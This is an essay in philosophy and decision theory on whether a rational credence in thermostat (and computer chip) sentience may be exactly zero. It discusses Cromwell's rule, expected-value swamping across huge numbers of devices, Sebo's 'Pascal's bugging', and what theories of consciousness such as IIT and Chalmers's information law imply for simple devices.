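# Regularity, Cromwell's rule and whether credence in thermostat sentience may rationally be zero

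## What is being asked, and why does it matter whether the credence is zero or tiny?

Regularity is a proposed requirement that rational people give probability 0 only to what is impossible and probability 1 only to what is necessary. The British statistician Dennis Lindley recommended something very close to it as working advice and named it Cromwell's rule. Some philosophers accept the requirement. Hardly anyone thinks that a thermostat feels anything, but there is no agreed proof that it could not. If it could, then under regularity everyone must give some probability above 0 to the claim that it does.

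Whether a rational person may assign zero probability to thermostat sentience, or must assign at least a tiny one, matters mainly because there are a great many thermostats and far more computer chips, about which the same question arises. If someone weighs her options by multiplying the probability of each outcome by how much it matters, a tiny probability of sentience, multiplied by enough devices, may outweigh what is at stake for human beings. A probability of exactly 0 never has that effect, however many devices there are.

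### A device with three states

A household thermostat senses the room's temperature, compares it with a chosen temperature (the set point), and switches the heating on or off. In older mechanical thermostats, a coiled strip made of two metals that expand at different rates does nearly all of this. The coil turns as it cools, until a contact on its free end touches a fixed screw, current flows, and the gas valve opens. The set-point lever rotates the whole coil, which changes how far the free end must travel before the contacts meet, and the "comparison" is nothing more than that distance. A small magnet holds the contacts together until the room has warmed by several degrees, which keeps the heating from switching on and off too often.

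The thermostat came into the philosophy of mind as an example of belief. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, described a thermostat that turns the heat off one degree above the setting, turns it on one degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed to it no beliefs about anything else, including its own beliefs. McCarthy, a computer scientist, conceded that nobody needs this vocabulary to understand a thermostat, and that he was partly trying to provoke. He chose the example because it is simple enough to show exactly what ascribing a belief involves.

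Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, put the thermostat at the bottom of a similar scale. Dennett defines an "intentional system" as anything whose behaviour one can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and the thermostat is about the most degenerate case worth discussing. Even crediting it with beliefs about heat is too generous, since the same mechanism would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if connected to different parts.

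Unlike McCarthy and Dennett, Chalmers asked about feeling. In *The Conscious Mind*, he described the thermostat as an almost maximally simple information processor with three states, one leading to heating, one to cooling and one to no action, and wondered what it might be like to be one. He returned to the thermostat in his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"* Lloyd had offered small artificial neural networks as models of consciousness. Chalmers replied that anyone prepared to attribute consciousness to a handful of connected units had little reason to stop there, because a thermostat also takes an input, transforms it and produces an output.

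Chalmers's question is about experience of any kind. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A thermostat that had only neutral experiences would be conscious but not sentient. A thermostat therefore cannot be more likely to be sentient than to be conscious, and is presumably less likely.

The thermostat is useful to the argument because it is so simple. If a rational person may ever give probability 0 to a working device being sentient, she may surely do so for a thermostat. But if she has to give even a thermostat some probability of sentience, she has to do the same for almost anything more complicated.

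### Credences and the rules for them

A credence is a degree of belief, measured from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents two norms for credences. According to the first, probabilism, a person's credences across a set of rival possibilities should be non-negative and sum to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.001 that thermostats are sentient should have a credence of 0.999 that they are not.

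The second norm, conditionalization, governs learning. On learning some evidence E, a person should drop to 0 every possibility that E excludes and scale up the rest until they again sum to 1. Her new credence in a hypothesis H is then her old credence in H given E. Suppose that, before touching the radiators on a winter morning, she gives a credence of 0.1 to a broken wire between thermostat and boiler. A broken wire would certainly leave the radiators cold. With a sound wire the chance of cold radiators is 0.2, since the boiler may be between cycles. She finds them cold. Her credence in the broken wire goes to

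0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.1 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 0.36.

If she had started at 0, the top of the fraction would have been 0, and so would the answer. Neither more cold radiators nor an electrician's report would have changed that, as long as she kept updating in this way.

Cromwell's rule is Lindley's advice to reserve prior probabilities of 0 and 1 (the probabilities one assigns before seeing the evidence) for statements that are logically false or logically true. He would leave a small probability, perhaps one in a million, that the moon is made of green cheese. If he started at 0, even an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese could not raise that probability. The name comes from Oliver Cromwell's 1650 letter to the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland, in which he begged its members to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

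Regularity is the philosophers' version of Cromwell's rule, with "impossible" in place of "logically false". The two conditions can differ, since it may be metaphysically impossible for a thermostat to feel anything even though supposing that one does involves no contradiction. How much regularity requires therefore depends on the kind of possibility its defender has in mind.

All of this assumes that people have credences precise enough for the difference between 0 and 10⁻¹⁵ to mean something. Loewer (1998), in *Probability theory and epistemology*, reports that some critics of this approach think people do not have precise degrees of belief, and could not in general satisfy its conditions even if they did. The objection has some force here, since nobody can identify a credence of 10⁻¹⁵ by introspection. But regularity is a claim about an ideally rational person's credences, and 0 differs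 in kind from tiny positive values, as the cold radiators show. A person can sensibly ask whether any evidence should affect her view on thermostat sentience without being able to put a number on her doubt.

### The swamping calculation

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a stranger asks for $10 today and promises $20 tomorrow, accepting has positive expected value only if one's credence that he will pay exceeds one half, because 0.5 × $20 is $10.

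The same multiplication applies to devices that might be sentient. The figures here are invented for easy arithmetic. Suppose a decision affects N = 10¹² devices, and each device, if sentient, has a stake in the decision that is w = 10⁻³ times as large as one human's. If p is the credence that devices of this kind are sentient, their total expected stake, measured in human stakes, is N × w × p.

If p is one in a million, the expected stake is 10¹² × 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 1,000, so a person who is almost certain that the devices feel nothing would still have to give them, taken together, as much weight as a thousand people. If p is 10⁻¹⁵, the expected stake is a millionth of one person's, and she can ignore it. If p is 0, the expected stake is 0. On these figures, a tiny enough credence has the same practical effect as 0. The difference appears when the number of devices grows.

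| Credence in sentience | Expected stake of 10¹² devices | Expected stake of 10²⁴ devices |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 human stakes | 10¹⁵ human stakes |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 human stake | 10¹² human stakes |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000001 human stakes | 1,000,000 human stakes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The break-even credence is the one at which the devices together count for exactly one human stake. Setting N × w × p equal to 1 and solving for p gives

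p = 1/(N × w) = 1/(10¹² × 10⁻³) = 10⁻⁹.

Above one in a billion, the devices outweigh one person. As N rises, this break-even credence falls towards 0 but never reaches it. For any real credence p above 0, however small, w × p is also positive, so the devices outweigh the person once N exceeds the finite number 1/(w × p). If p is 10⁻¹⁵, a little over 10¹⁸ devices are enough. Among real numbers, 0 is therefore the only credence at which the devices don't outweigh the person for any finite N. An infinitesimal credence (one greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number) would have the same effect.

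Swamping requires N to be large relative to the competing stakes. Even if all 10¹² devices were certainly sentient, their combined stake would be 10¹² × 10⁻³, or a billion human stakes. Against a decision in which ten billion people each had a full stake, the break-even credence would be 10, which is impossible because a credence cannot exceed 1.

If thermostats of one design are sentient at all, presumably all of them are. On that assumption, a credence of 10⁻⁶ means there is a one-in-a-million chance that a billion human stakes are in play. Otherwise, nothing is at stake. The expected stake of 1,000 is the probability-weighted average of these two outcomes and not a forecast, since 1,000 is not a possible result. A vaccine that will save about a thousand people has the same expected value but is a very different bet.

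The credence is also only one of the factors. If a sentient thermostat had nothing at stake, even a high p would make no difference. If a decision were equally likely to help or harm the devices, and by equal amounts, the gains and losses would cancel in expectation even with p above 0. Someone might also refuse to add up small stakes. Vinding, in *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, mentions a view on which no quantity of "micro-discomfort" in electrons or bacteria can be collectively worse than a single instance of extreme suffering. He argues that what matters for setting priorities is whether the probability and weight of suffering in simple systems are together large enough to deserve any priority, not whether such suffering can be ruled out. He is right about priorities, and this explains why the credence in thermostat sentience can interest an epistemologist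 while many people with practical decisions to make ignore it.

Large numbers can dominate an expected-value calculation even when none of the probabilities are tiny. Reducing Suffering's *Bacteria, Plants, and Graded Sentience* uses a 40% probability that insects are sentient and a 50% chance of weighing each at one tenth of a human or more, which together give an insect at least 0.02 of a human's weight. With about 10¹⁸ insects, their expected weight is roughly that of 10¹⁶ humans, compared with some 10¹⁰ actual humans. Whether a credence may ever be 0 doesn't matter in this example, because few people who had looked at the evidence on insects would want to use 0, whereas most people would start with 0 for a thermostat.

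### Pascal's bugging

Sebo (2023) named the problem in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*. It descends from "Pascal's mugging", a puzzle Sebo credits to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, as Balfour summarises it in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger talks a fictional Blaise Pascal out of his wallet by promising an astronomically large reward. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but he maximises expected utility, and the promised reward is large enough to outweigh his doubt.

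Sebo makes a similar argument about microbes instead of a promise. Suppose microbes have an astronomically low chance of being sentient and, if sentient, can each experience only an astronomically low amount of welfare. If there are enough of them, a utilitarian who follows standard decision theory may have to prioritize them over humans and other large animals, all else equal. Sebo imagines choosing between future populations of some number of mammals, a quintillion (10¹⁸) times as many insects, and a septillion (10²⁴) times as many microbes. Depending on the probabilities and the welfare at stake, one might have to choose the insects over the mammals and the microbes over the insects. He suggests nematodes, microscopic worms with about 300 neurons each, as a real candidate. He cites an informal estimate of 10²³ to 10²⁴ neurons on Earth, most of them in small land arthropods, fish and nematodes.

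Sebo compares this with a gamble on bringing vast numbers of happy people into existence in the far future. Those people would certainly be sentient but will very probably never exist, whereas the microbes certainly exist but are very probably not sentient. The expected value is calculated the same way in both cases. The bugging is harder to escape than the mugging, though. When a mugger raises his offer, his victim can reasonably trust him less, and if trust falls fast enough, the expected value does not grow without limit. Counting another billion microbes or thermostats gives nobody a reason to think each of them less likely to feel, so the credence stays the same as N rises.

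Sebo considers accepting the conclusion, and warns that human bias would make it seem implausible even if it were correct. He also considers giving up part of utilitarianism, or the part of decision theory that takes every remote possibility into account. Two of his other replies keep the theory and change the estimates used in it. On the "no expected welfare" reply, the probability that microbes are sentient is 0, so they contribute nothing however many there are. On the "low expected welfare" reply, the probability is above 0, but it and the possible welfare are so small that other populations still have more expected welfare in total. Sebo prefers the second because he thinks it would be rash to say there is no chance that microbes are sentient.

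In the table's terms, the low-welfare reply is the claim that N × w × p is small. That may well be true, but someone who relies on it has to be willing to change her mind if the count of microbes goes up or a better theory of consciousness raises p. She also needs grounds for choosing a credence of 10⁻¹⁵ over 10⁻⁶, and it is not obvious where she would find them. The no-welfare reply requires neither a count nor a choice between small credences. It requires a credence of exactly 0, which regularity forbids unless microbial sentience is impossible. The same is true for thermostats, though the no-welfare reply is more tempting there because a thermostat is so much simpler than a microbe.

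Sebo notes a similar contrast in what people know and can do. People with no knowledge of microbe welfare and no power over it may be able to ignore microbes, but people with very little of either must also count microbes in their calculations, which may or may not change the result.

### Credence, belief and decision

People can easily confuse three questions: what credence to have in thermostat sentience, whether to believe outright that thermostats feel nothing, and what to do about them. Outright belief is the yes-or-no attitude people express when they simply assert something, and it has no number attached.

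Belief, credence and action are distinct in everyday life. A man who left home this morning believes that he turned the heating off. If asked, he says "yes" without mentioning probabilities, though his credence is perhaps 0.99. Before a month abroad, he may drive back to check, because the detour is short and heating an empty house for a month is expensive. He still believes the heating is off, and his credence need not have changed, but checking is now sensible because the stakes are higher. People also guard against things they do not believe will happen, for example by fitting a smoke alarm.

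A person could consistently have a credence of 10⁻¹² in thermostat sentience, believe outright that thermostats feel nothing, and do nothing for their welfare. Her confident assertion that "thermostats don't feel anything" is therefore poor evidence that her credence is 0. If she concedes to a philosopher that she cannot strictly rule out thermostat sentience, she has conceded something about her credence, but she has not yet said what she believes or agreed to do anything.

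The literature on sentience often fails to separate practical assumptions clearly from probabilities. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) report in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* that Sebo, in his book *The Moral Circle*, sets out two policies and stays neutral between them. One multiplies the probability of a harm by its size. The other is precautionary and assumes, for practical purposes, that a harm will occur if it might. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that a one-in-a-trillion chance of harm is too small to justify assuming that the harm will occur, and that nobody could consistently assume all possible harms, because some exclude each other (a victim cannot both die now and feel pain later). These objections are sound against the precautionary policy, but they don't affect the multiplying policy or the swamping calculation based on it. That calculation multiplies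 the harm by its probability, even if that is one in a trillion, and doesn't require assuming that thermostats feel.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch offers a different kind of standard in *The Edge of Sentience*, which Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also review. Birch calls a system a "sentience candidate" when the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that policy-makers would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to identify the risks and design precautions. Adult insects meet this standard, but plants do not. Because the standard concerns what policy-makers should consider, someone with a credence of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻¹⁵ in thermostat sentience could exclude thermostats without settling whether a credence of 0 would be rational.

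Of the three grounds for setting thermostats aside, only dogmatism makes the credence itself 0. Dogmatism, which is not a pejorative term here, means giving credence 0 to a hypothesis that others regard as a live possibility and holding that this is rational. Credence rounding replaces a tiny credence with 0 to simplify reasoning, so the figure in the calculation is 0 though one's considered credence may not be. Practical certainty leaves the credence above 0 and concerns what one may take for granted in deliberation. A decision-maker could also exclude thermostats by probability discounting, a rule for ignoring any outcome whose probability is below some threshold, but the rule does not supply the credence she would need to compare with that threshold.

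## Why might a thermostat or a computer chip be sentient, and what does a zero commit us to denying?

How low one's credence in thermostat sentience can be depends on which theories of consciousness one takes seriously. A few theories imply that a thermostat has experiences, several leave the matter open, and some of the best-known scientific theories rule it out. To have a credence of exactly 0 in thermostat sentience, even someone who favours a theory that rules out thermostat experiences must give no credence to the theories that imply or allow them, or be certain that a thermostat would feel nothing good or bad if one of those theories were true.

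Theories often have different implications for thermostats than for a computer's central processing unit (CPU), the chip that carries out a program's instructions. Some support sentience more strongly in the computer, others in the thermostat.

### Chalmers on information

Chalmers's question about what it is like to be a thermostat comes from a proposal about information, which he defines, following Gregory Bateson, as a "difference that makes a difference". A light switch can rest at countless positions, but the light responds only to whether the switch is roughly up or roughly down, so only two states of the switch make a difference to the light. Experiences also stand in relations of similarity and difference. Colour experiences, for example, form a three-dimensional space. Chalmers observes that an experience has the same structure as the brain processes underlying it, and he proposes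 as a basic law that information has both a physical and an experiential aspect.

If the law covers all information, a thermostat has three experiences, one for each of its physical states, which differ from one another but have no further structure. Chalmers compares them to an all-black, an all-white and an all-grey visual field, but adds that even this comparison makes them too rich. The law may need a restriction, though. Perhaps information has an experiential side only if the system amplifies it, so that it can make a large difference later, or only if a certain kind of causation is involved. Chalmers concedes that such a restriction could exclude thermostats. He suspects that the law is restricted, but that thermostats may qualify anyway.

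In his main argument, Chalmers asks where experience would stop as we move from people to mice, fish, slugs, simple neural networks and finally thermostats. A fish makes many perceptual distinctions. If it had no experience, then somewhere between people and fish, either rich experience would vanish abruptly or some animals would have experience much poorer than their perception. Chalmers finds it more natural to suppose that experience gets simpler as perception does, and that something like a thermostat has the simplest experience. He also thinks any exact threshold would be arbitrary, because it would mean that n elements are too few for consciousness but n + 1 are enough.

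The point about thresholds assumes that consciousness has no borderline cases. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) lists this among ten features that a reasonable theorist might consider essential to consciousness, and argues that we do not know which of the ten are essential. If consciousness can be borderline, as baldness can, it could fade out somewhere between slugs and thermostats without a sharp line. Chalmers himself calls conscious thermostats only "one reasonable way that things might go", and says he is much more confident of his dualism than of panpsychism.

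*The Conscious Mind* allows that a thermostat or a CPU might have experience, but only the unrestricted law, under which there is experience wherever there is causation, implies that they do. Chalmers expects any experience a compact disc player has to be no more than a "flat" structure of bits, and presumably he would expect little more of a CPU.

### Panpsychism and heaps

Panpsychism is, broadly, the view that consciousness is a fundamental feature of matter and exists more or less everywhere. Panpsychists need not attribute experience to thermostats, and many deny that ordinary objects are subjects of experience. Even if electrons have experiences, a large collection of electrons may not have one of its own. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, quote William James's example of twelve men who are each given one word of a twelve-word sentence. Even when the men stand close together,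 there is no consciousness of the whole sentence. Leibniz, whom Tononi and Koch list as a panpsychist, likewise treated a flock of sheep or a heap of stones as a mere aggregate with no mind of its own.

Chalmers says something similar about rocks. He would say that a rock contains systems that have experiences, but not quite that the rock itself has them, just as his office contains him but doesn't have his experiences. He is more willing to speak of a thermostat's experiences because we single out a thermostat as an information processor, with one obvious set of states.

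If panpsychism about particles is true, there is experience in a thermostat's matter, but the thermostat itself may or may not have any. The same is true of a CPU. If only the particles feel, a working thermostat contains no more subjects than the same metal would in a scrapyard.

### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004, starts from features that all experience supposedly has, such as unity, and works out what a physical system must be like to have them. Its central quantity, Φ (phi), measures how much more a system can constrain its own past and future states as a whole than its parts can separately. To calculate Φ, one divides the system where the division makes the least difference and measures how much changes. If nothing changes, Φ is 0 and the system has no experience. To have experience, a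 system with some integration must also be more integrated than anything that overlaps with it, which is why, in this theory, two people in conversation do not make up a third mind.

Proponents of the theory often use a photodiode, a light sensor, as their example of a simple device. *Qualia* (Balduzzi and Tononi, 2009) describes it as something that presumably sees nothing. It distinguishes only light from dark and so generates log₂(2) = 1 bit of information, whereas a person who sees a lit screen has ruled out a vast number of other experiences.

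By 2014, whether a photodiode counted as conscious depended on its wiring. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) describes a photodiode made of a detector and a "predictor". The detector has two inputs from outside and one from the predictor, and it turns on when at least two of the three are active. Once outside light has turned it on, the detector activates the predictor, which then supplies one of the two inputs the detector needs, so a single outside input is enough at the next step. Each part constrains the other's past and future, Φ is 1, and on this account the device is minimally conscious. Its experience is roughly "it is like this rather than not like this" and includes nothing about light. A two-state temperature sensor with the same internal wiring would therefore have the same experience. If the predictor sent nothing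 back to the detector, there would be no experience.

Whether a household thermostat has any experience according to IIT thus depends on feedback inside the device. The obvious feedback loop runs outside it, through the boiler and the room. But in older mechanical models, the magnet that holds the contacts together changes how far the coil must turn before they separate, much as the predictor changes how much light the detector needs. This suggests that these models might have some experience according to IIT, but nobody can confirm it by calculation. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, point out that nobody has computed Φ for any real physical system, and that it is not well defined when a system's next state depends on its earlier history as well as its present state. One would also have to compare the thermostat with every overlapping piece of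 matter, at every possible scale.

Critics often say the theory attributes consciousness to more things than it does. Brette, in *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?*, writes that it assigns consciousness to virtually everything, including thermostats. Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, writes that thermostats and photodiodes have small but nonzero values of Φ, and that Tononi cheerfully accepts this. The claim about Φ is right for devices with internal feedback, but devices in which signals pass only one way have a Φ of zero.

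Tononi and Koch say that consciousness is not everywhere, and that a grain of sand has no experience if it has no distinguishable states. Barrett and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to integrated information theory, think it implies instead that conscious regions fill all of space, though most are "ontological dust" with hardly any content. On their reading, a thermostat's matter always belongs to some conscious region, but that region need not have the same boundaries as the thermostat.

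Tononi and Koch suspect that, under IIT, a conventional computer would break up into many tiny systems of low Φ, because each element in a digital circuit connects to only a few others. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) notes that this would hold whatever program the computer ran, even a flawless simulation of a human brain. Tononi and Koch compare such a simulation to one of a giant star, which doesn't bend space around the computer.

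Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, checked the reasoning on pairs of small systems built from simple on/off units. In each pair, one system was a basic stored-program computer that perfectly simulated the other. By the theory's measures, the two did the same things but did not have the same experience. This result held regardless of what the simulated system did.

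Under the theory, a CPU as a whole therefore has little or no consciousness. The difference between "little" and "no" matters for the swamping calculation, because if a chip breaks up into a great many minimal subjects, each with an experience like the photodiode's, it adds all of them to N. The low Φ also reflects how engineers usually wire chips. Aaronson's best-known objection is that, under the theory, a simple grid of logic gates can have arbitrarily high Φ if it is large enough, even when every gate is inactive. Barrett and colleagues reply that such a grid would experience only an empty space that never changes.

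### A goal in the device

Functionalists think a state counts as a pain or a belief because of its causal role, whatever it is made of. Illusionists think that experience, conceived as something private and irreducible to anything physical, is an illusion, and that the task is to explain why we seem to have it. Neither view implies that a thermostat feels anything, but neither can rule thermostats out merely because they are made of metal.

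Jackmastermind, in *Complexity is a cop-out*, leans towards illusionism and thinks that preferences are what matter morally. If a thermostat's set point counts as a preference, it might be wrong to leave the windows open in winter. Many functionalists would object that the device is too simple to count. Jackmastermind replies that complexity can't be what matters, because nobody thinks a Rube Goldberg machine deserves more concern for being complicated. If a thermostat lacks some property that matters, the functionalist should name it and explain why it matters. A functionalist who doesn't is like someone who ignores the welfare of brown-eyed people because they have only ever known people with blue eyes.

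Having a goal is not the same as having an experience. McCarthy ascribed both a goal and beliefs to the thermostat without suggesting that it felt the cold. Under functionalism, a thermostat could be sentient only if a set point and a switch could fill the causal role of feeling, and most functionalists think that role is much more demanding. Whether functionalism allows a sentient CPU depends on the program, since the same chip can run a spreadsheet or control a heating system.

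Reducing Suffering defends a graded view, on which consciousness comes in degrees and our concern should not fall quite to zero even for bacteria. It also mentions possible wagers about operations in computers. In a note added in 2016, it calls talk of the "probability of sentience" confused, because many disagreements about consciousness are mostly ethical. If this is right, asking how likely a thermostat is to be sentient really means asking how much to care about a thing built like that. Regularity does not constrain the answer, because it applies to credences and not to degrees of concern. But someone who only leans towards this view still has some credence that there is a fact about whether a thermostat is sentient, and needs a credence about what that fact is.

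### Theories that exclude thermostats

According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it is available throughout a system for flexible thought, planning and report. A thermostat sends one signal to one switch. Higher-order theories require a system to represent its own mental states, and McCarthy's thermostat had no beliefs about its beliefs. Both kinds of theory therefore exclude the thermostat, as well as a CPU considered simply as a chip.

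A CPU running the right program might be conscious according to workspace theory. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* notes that it appears possible to implement the features of a workspace in conventional systems. Schwitzgebel cites a 2017 article in which Stanislas Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and a co-author argued that self-driving cars could be conscious after a few straightforward changes. Dehaene is a leading defender of workspace theory, and Lau of higher-order theory. According to IIT, by contrast, a two-part sensor may be a subject, but a computer driving a car probably isn't one.

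Recurrent processing theory is less demanding. According to the review *Consciousness in the Brain*, its defenders argue that feedback within sensory processing may be enough for experience, even if the subject cannot report it. Taken very literally, the theory might imply that a thermostat with internal feedback has experiences, although the evidence for the theory comes from brains.

Biological theories exclude both devices. Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* is the main recent statement of the view that consciousness needs a living substrate. *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon*, which discusses Chalmers's thermostat, treats consciousness as an adaptation to the problems of living and so denies that most non-living things could be conscious. The word "most" allows exceptions, but a thermostat is unlikely to be one because it has no problems of living.

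| View | Thermostat | CPU |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers's law, unrestricted | Implies experience | Implies experience |
| Chalmers's law, restricted | Allows it, depending on the restriction | Allows it, depending on the restriction |
| Panpsychism about particles | Implies it for the particles, allows it for the device | Implies it for the particles, allows it for the chip |
| Integrated information theory | Allows it with internal feedback, excludes it without | Little or none for the whole chip, perhaps a little in many parts |
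| Functionalism and illusionism in general | Allow it if the role is simple enough | Allow it, depending on the program |
| Global workspace and higher-order theories | Exclude it | Exclude it for the bare chip, allow it with a suitable program |
| Biological naturalism | Excludes it | Excludes it |

The exclusions hold only if the theories state conditions that every conscious thing must meet. A neuroscientist may accept that a workspace distinguishes conscious from unconscious processing in human brains and have no opinion about anything else. For IIT, Barrett and colleagues distinguish a "strong" version, which identifies experience with the theory's quantities everywhere in the universe, from a "weak" version, which claims only that certain measures go along with consciousness in particular experiments. A weak version of workspace theory would fit the same laboratory data as a strong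 one but have no implications for thermostats.

Several of the ten features on Schwitzgebel's list would rule out thermostat sentience more directly if they were essential to experience. For example, if every experience must be able to interact flexibly with other thoughts and experiences, then nothing that happens merely as part of a simple reflex is an experience, and a thermostat has only simple reflexes. Schwitzgebel thinks neither introspection nor conceptual analysis can establish that this feature is essential. That is a reason to doubt that credence in thermostat sentience should be zero, but only a weak reason to think thermostats are sentient.

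### What philosophers accept

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked academic philosophers which groups of things have at least some conscious members. About 2% accepted or leaned towards consciousness in particles, 7% in plants, 3% in the AI systems of the day and 39% in future AI systems. The list did not include thermostats. A 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, which Schwitzgebel cites, produced figures of 25% for AI consciousness within ten years and 70% by 2100.

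These percentages are shares of philosophers, not credences. A philosopher who rejects consciousness in particles may still think there is a one-in-twenty chance of it, and the fact that 2% of a profession agrees is no reason to adopt a credence of 0.02. But the survey does show that a minority of specialists, after thinking about it, hold that very simple things are conscious. Someone who gives every such view a credence of 0 has to be certain that all these people are wrong.

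### Adding up the theories

Simon and Long (2023), in *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious*, recommend assessing AI systems by taking the leading theories of consciousness, identifying indicators associated with each, and checking whether a system has them. The law of total probability combines theory-by-theory verdicts of this kind into a single credence. Let S be the claim that a given thermostat is sentient, and let the Ts be rival theories, exactly one of which is true. Then

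P(S) = sum of P(T) × P(S given T).

One multiplies one's credence in each theory by the probability of sentience if that theory is true, and adds the results. To be complete, the list of theories must end with an entry for those nobody has thought of yet.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone divides her credence among three theories and ignores the rest. She gives 0.9 to a strict theory on which only living things can be conscious, 0.09 to IIT and 0.01 to Chalmers's unrestricted law. She puts the probability that the thermostat is sentient at 0 if the strict theory is true, at 0.0001 if IIT is true and at 0.01 if Chalmers's law is true. Her credence in S is then

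(0.9 × 0) + (0.09 × 0.0001) + (0.01 × 0.01) = 0 + 0.000009 + 0.0001 = 0.000109.

She favours a theory that rules out sentience in thermostats, but her credence that they are sentient is still about one in 9,000. More than nine tenths of that credence comes from the theory she finds least plausible. On the earlier figures for 10¹² devices, the expected stake is 109,000 human stakes. To get below the break-even credence of one in a billion while keeping the other two theories in the same proportion, she would have to raise her credence in her favoured theory from 0.9 to about 0.999999. The evidence for any current theory of consciousness supports far less confidence than that.

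No term in the sum can be negative, so P(S) is 0 only if every term is 0, and a term is 0 only if one of its two factors is 0. For each theory on the list, a credence of 0 in thermostat sentience therefore commits her either to giving the theory a credence of 0 or to being certain that thermostats are not sentient if the theory is true. This includes the theories nobody has thought of, and it holds whether or not the true theory of consciousness is a necessary truth.

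The law doesn't determine which credence to settle first. Someone might be more certain that thermostats feel nothing than she is of any theory, and adjust her credences in theories to fit. Let T be any theory on which thermostats are definitely sentient. If P(S) is 0, then P(T) must also be 0, because T entails S. This is consistent, and people do reject theories for having absurd consequences, but usually an absurd consequence only makes a theory much less credible. Here it has to reduce the credence in T to 0, and conditionalizing on successful experiments could then never raise it.

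### Experience, and experience that feels good or bad

Sentience takes more than experience. Let E be the claim that the thermostat has experiences, and V the claim that some of them feel good or bad. For each theory that leaves E possible,

P(S given T) = P(E given T) × P(V given E and T).

The numbers in the example break down like this:

| Theory | Credence in the theory | Has experience, given the theory | Feels good or bad, given experience | Contribution to P(S) |
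|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only living things | 0.9 | 0 | not needed | 0 |
| Integrated information theory | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.000009 |
| Chalmers's unrestricted law | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

A zero can go in either of the middle columns. Chalmers's law plainly implies that a thermostat has experiences, so someone who puts a zero under "has experience" in every row must either deny that implication or remove that row by giving the law a credence of 0. Someone who puts the zero under "feels good or bad" can leave the law's 0.01 unchanged. She accepts that the thermostat may have experiences but is certain that none of them is pleasant or unpleasant.

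A very low figure in that column is defensible. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers argues that many everyday perceptions and thoughts seem neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and that standard scientific models of feeling include a neutral state. He imagines "philosophical Vulcans", who see, think and pursue projects but never enjoy or suffer anything. If people have neutral experiences, a thermostat's might be neutral too. The description "it is like this rather than not like this" doesn't suggest that either condition is unpleasant. Barrett and colleagues find it hard to see how IIT could capture the capacity for suffering.

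The thermostat's goal adds little to the case for its sentience either. Chalmers cites neuroscientists who argue that separate brain systems handle "wanting" (motivation) and "liking" (pleasure), and that each can occur without the other. A set point looks more like a very primitive want than like pleasure.

But all this supports a low probability, not zero. Some philosophers hold that every conscious state involves some feeling of good or bad. If they are right, V follows from E, so the figure in the column is 1. Someone else might think that feeling bad just is being in a state that one's system works to end, as a thermostat in a cold room is. Anyone who puts 0 in the column has to give a credence of 0 to both views, and to any other view on which a thermostat's experiences might feel good or bad. Chalmers's law and IIT do not explain what would make a simple device's experience unpleasant,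 but neither implies that the figure is 0.

Zero credence in thermostat sentience would also leave open whether thermostats matter morally. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan, a conscious being that feels no pleasure or suffering, to save an hour's travel. He tentatively holds that the capacity for consciousness is enough for a being to matter morally in its own right. If he is right, a thermostat with only neutral experiences would not be sentient but could still matter.

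## Why should a rational person never give a possibility zero credence, and do the reasons apply to thermostats?

Regularity began as a claim about bets. In 1955 the philosopher Abner Shimony argued that a person with irregular credences will accept bets on which she can lose but cannot win. That same year the mathematician John Kemeny argued the converse, that regular credences protect her from all such bets. Rudolf Carnap combined the two results in 1971 and called this protection "strict coherence".

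By 1980, arguments for regularity had shifted their emphasis to learning. Brian Skyrms argued that giving credence 1 to something possibly false amounts to refusing to change one's mind whatever happens, and David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, made regularity a condition on any reasonable initial credences. Lindley's advice about the green cheese is based on the same idea.

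Regularity has never been universally accepted. Pruss (2021), in *On two arguments for Bayesian regularity*, counts it as part of standard Bayesianism. A reader replied that Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, who founded the subjective approach to probability, did not think it was required. De Canson, in *Humble Epistemology*, finds the idea behind regularity appealing but calls the arguments for regularity "notoriously unsatisfactory" and defends a weaker norm.

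In *Regularity Reformulated*, Tang picks out three of these arguments, which concern learning, betting and the strength of evidence. They are about possibilities in general, so if thermostat sentience is possible in the relevant sense, each should show what is wrong with giving it a credence of 0.

### Why a zero never moves

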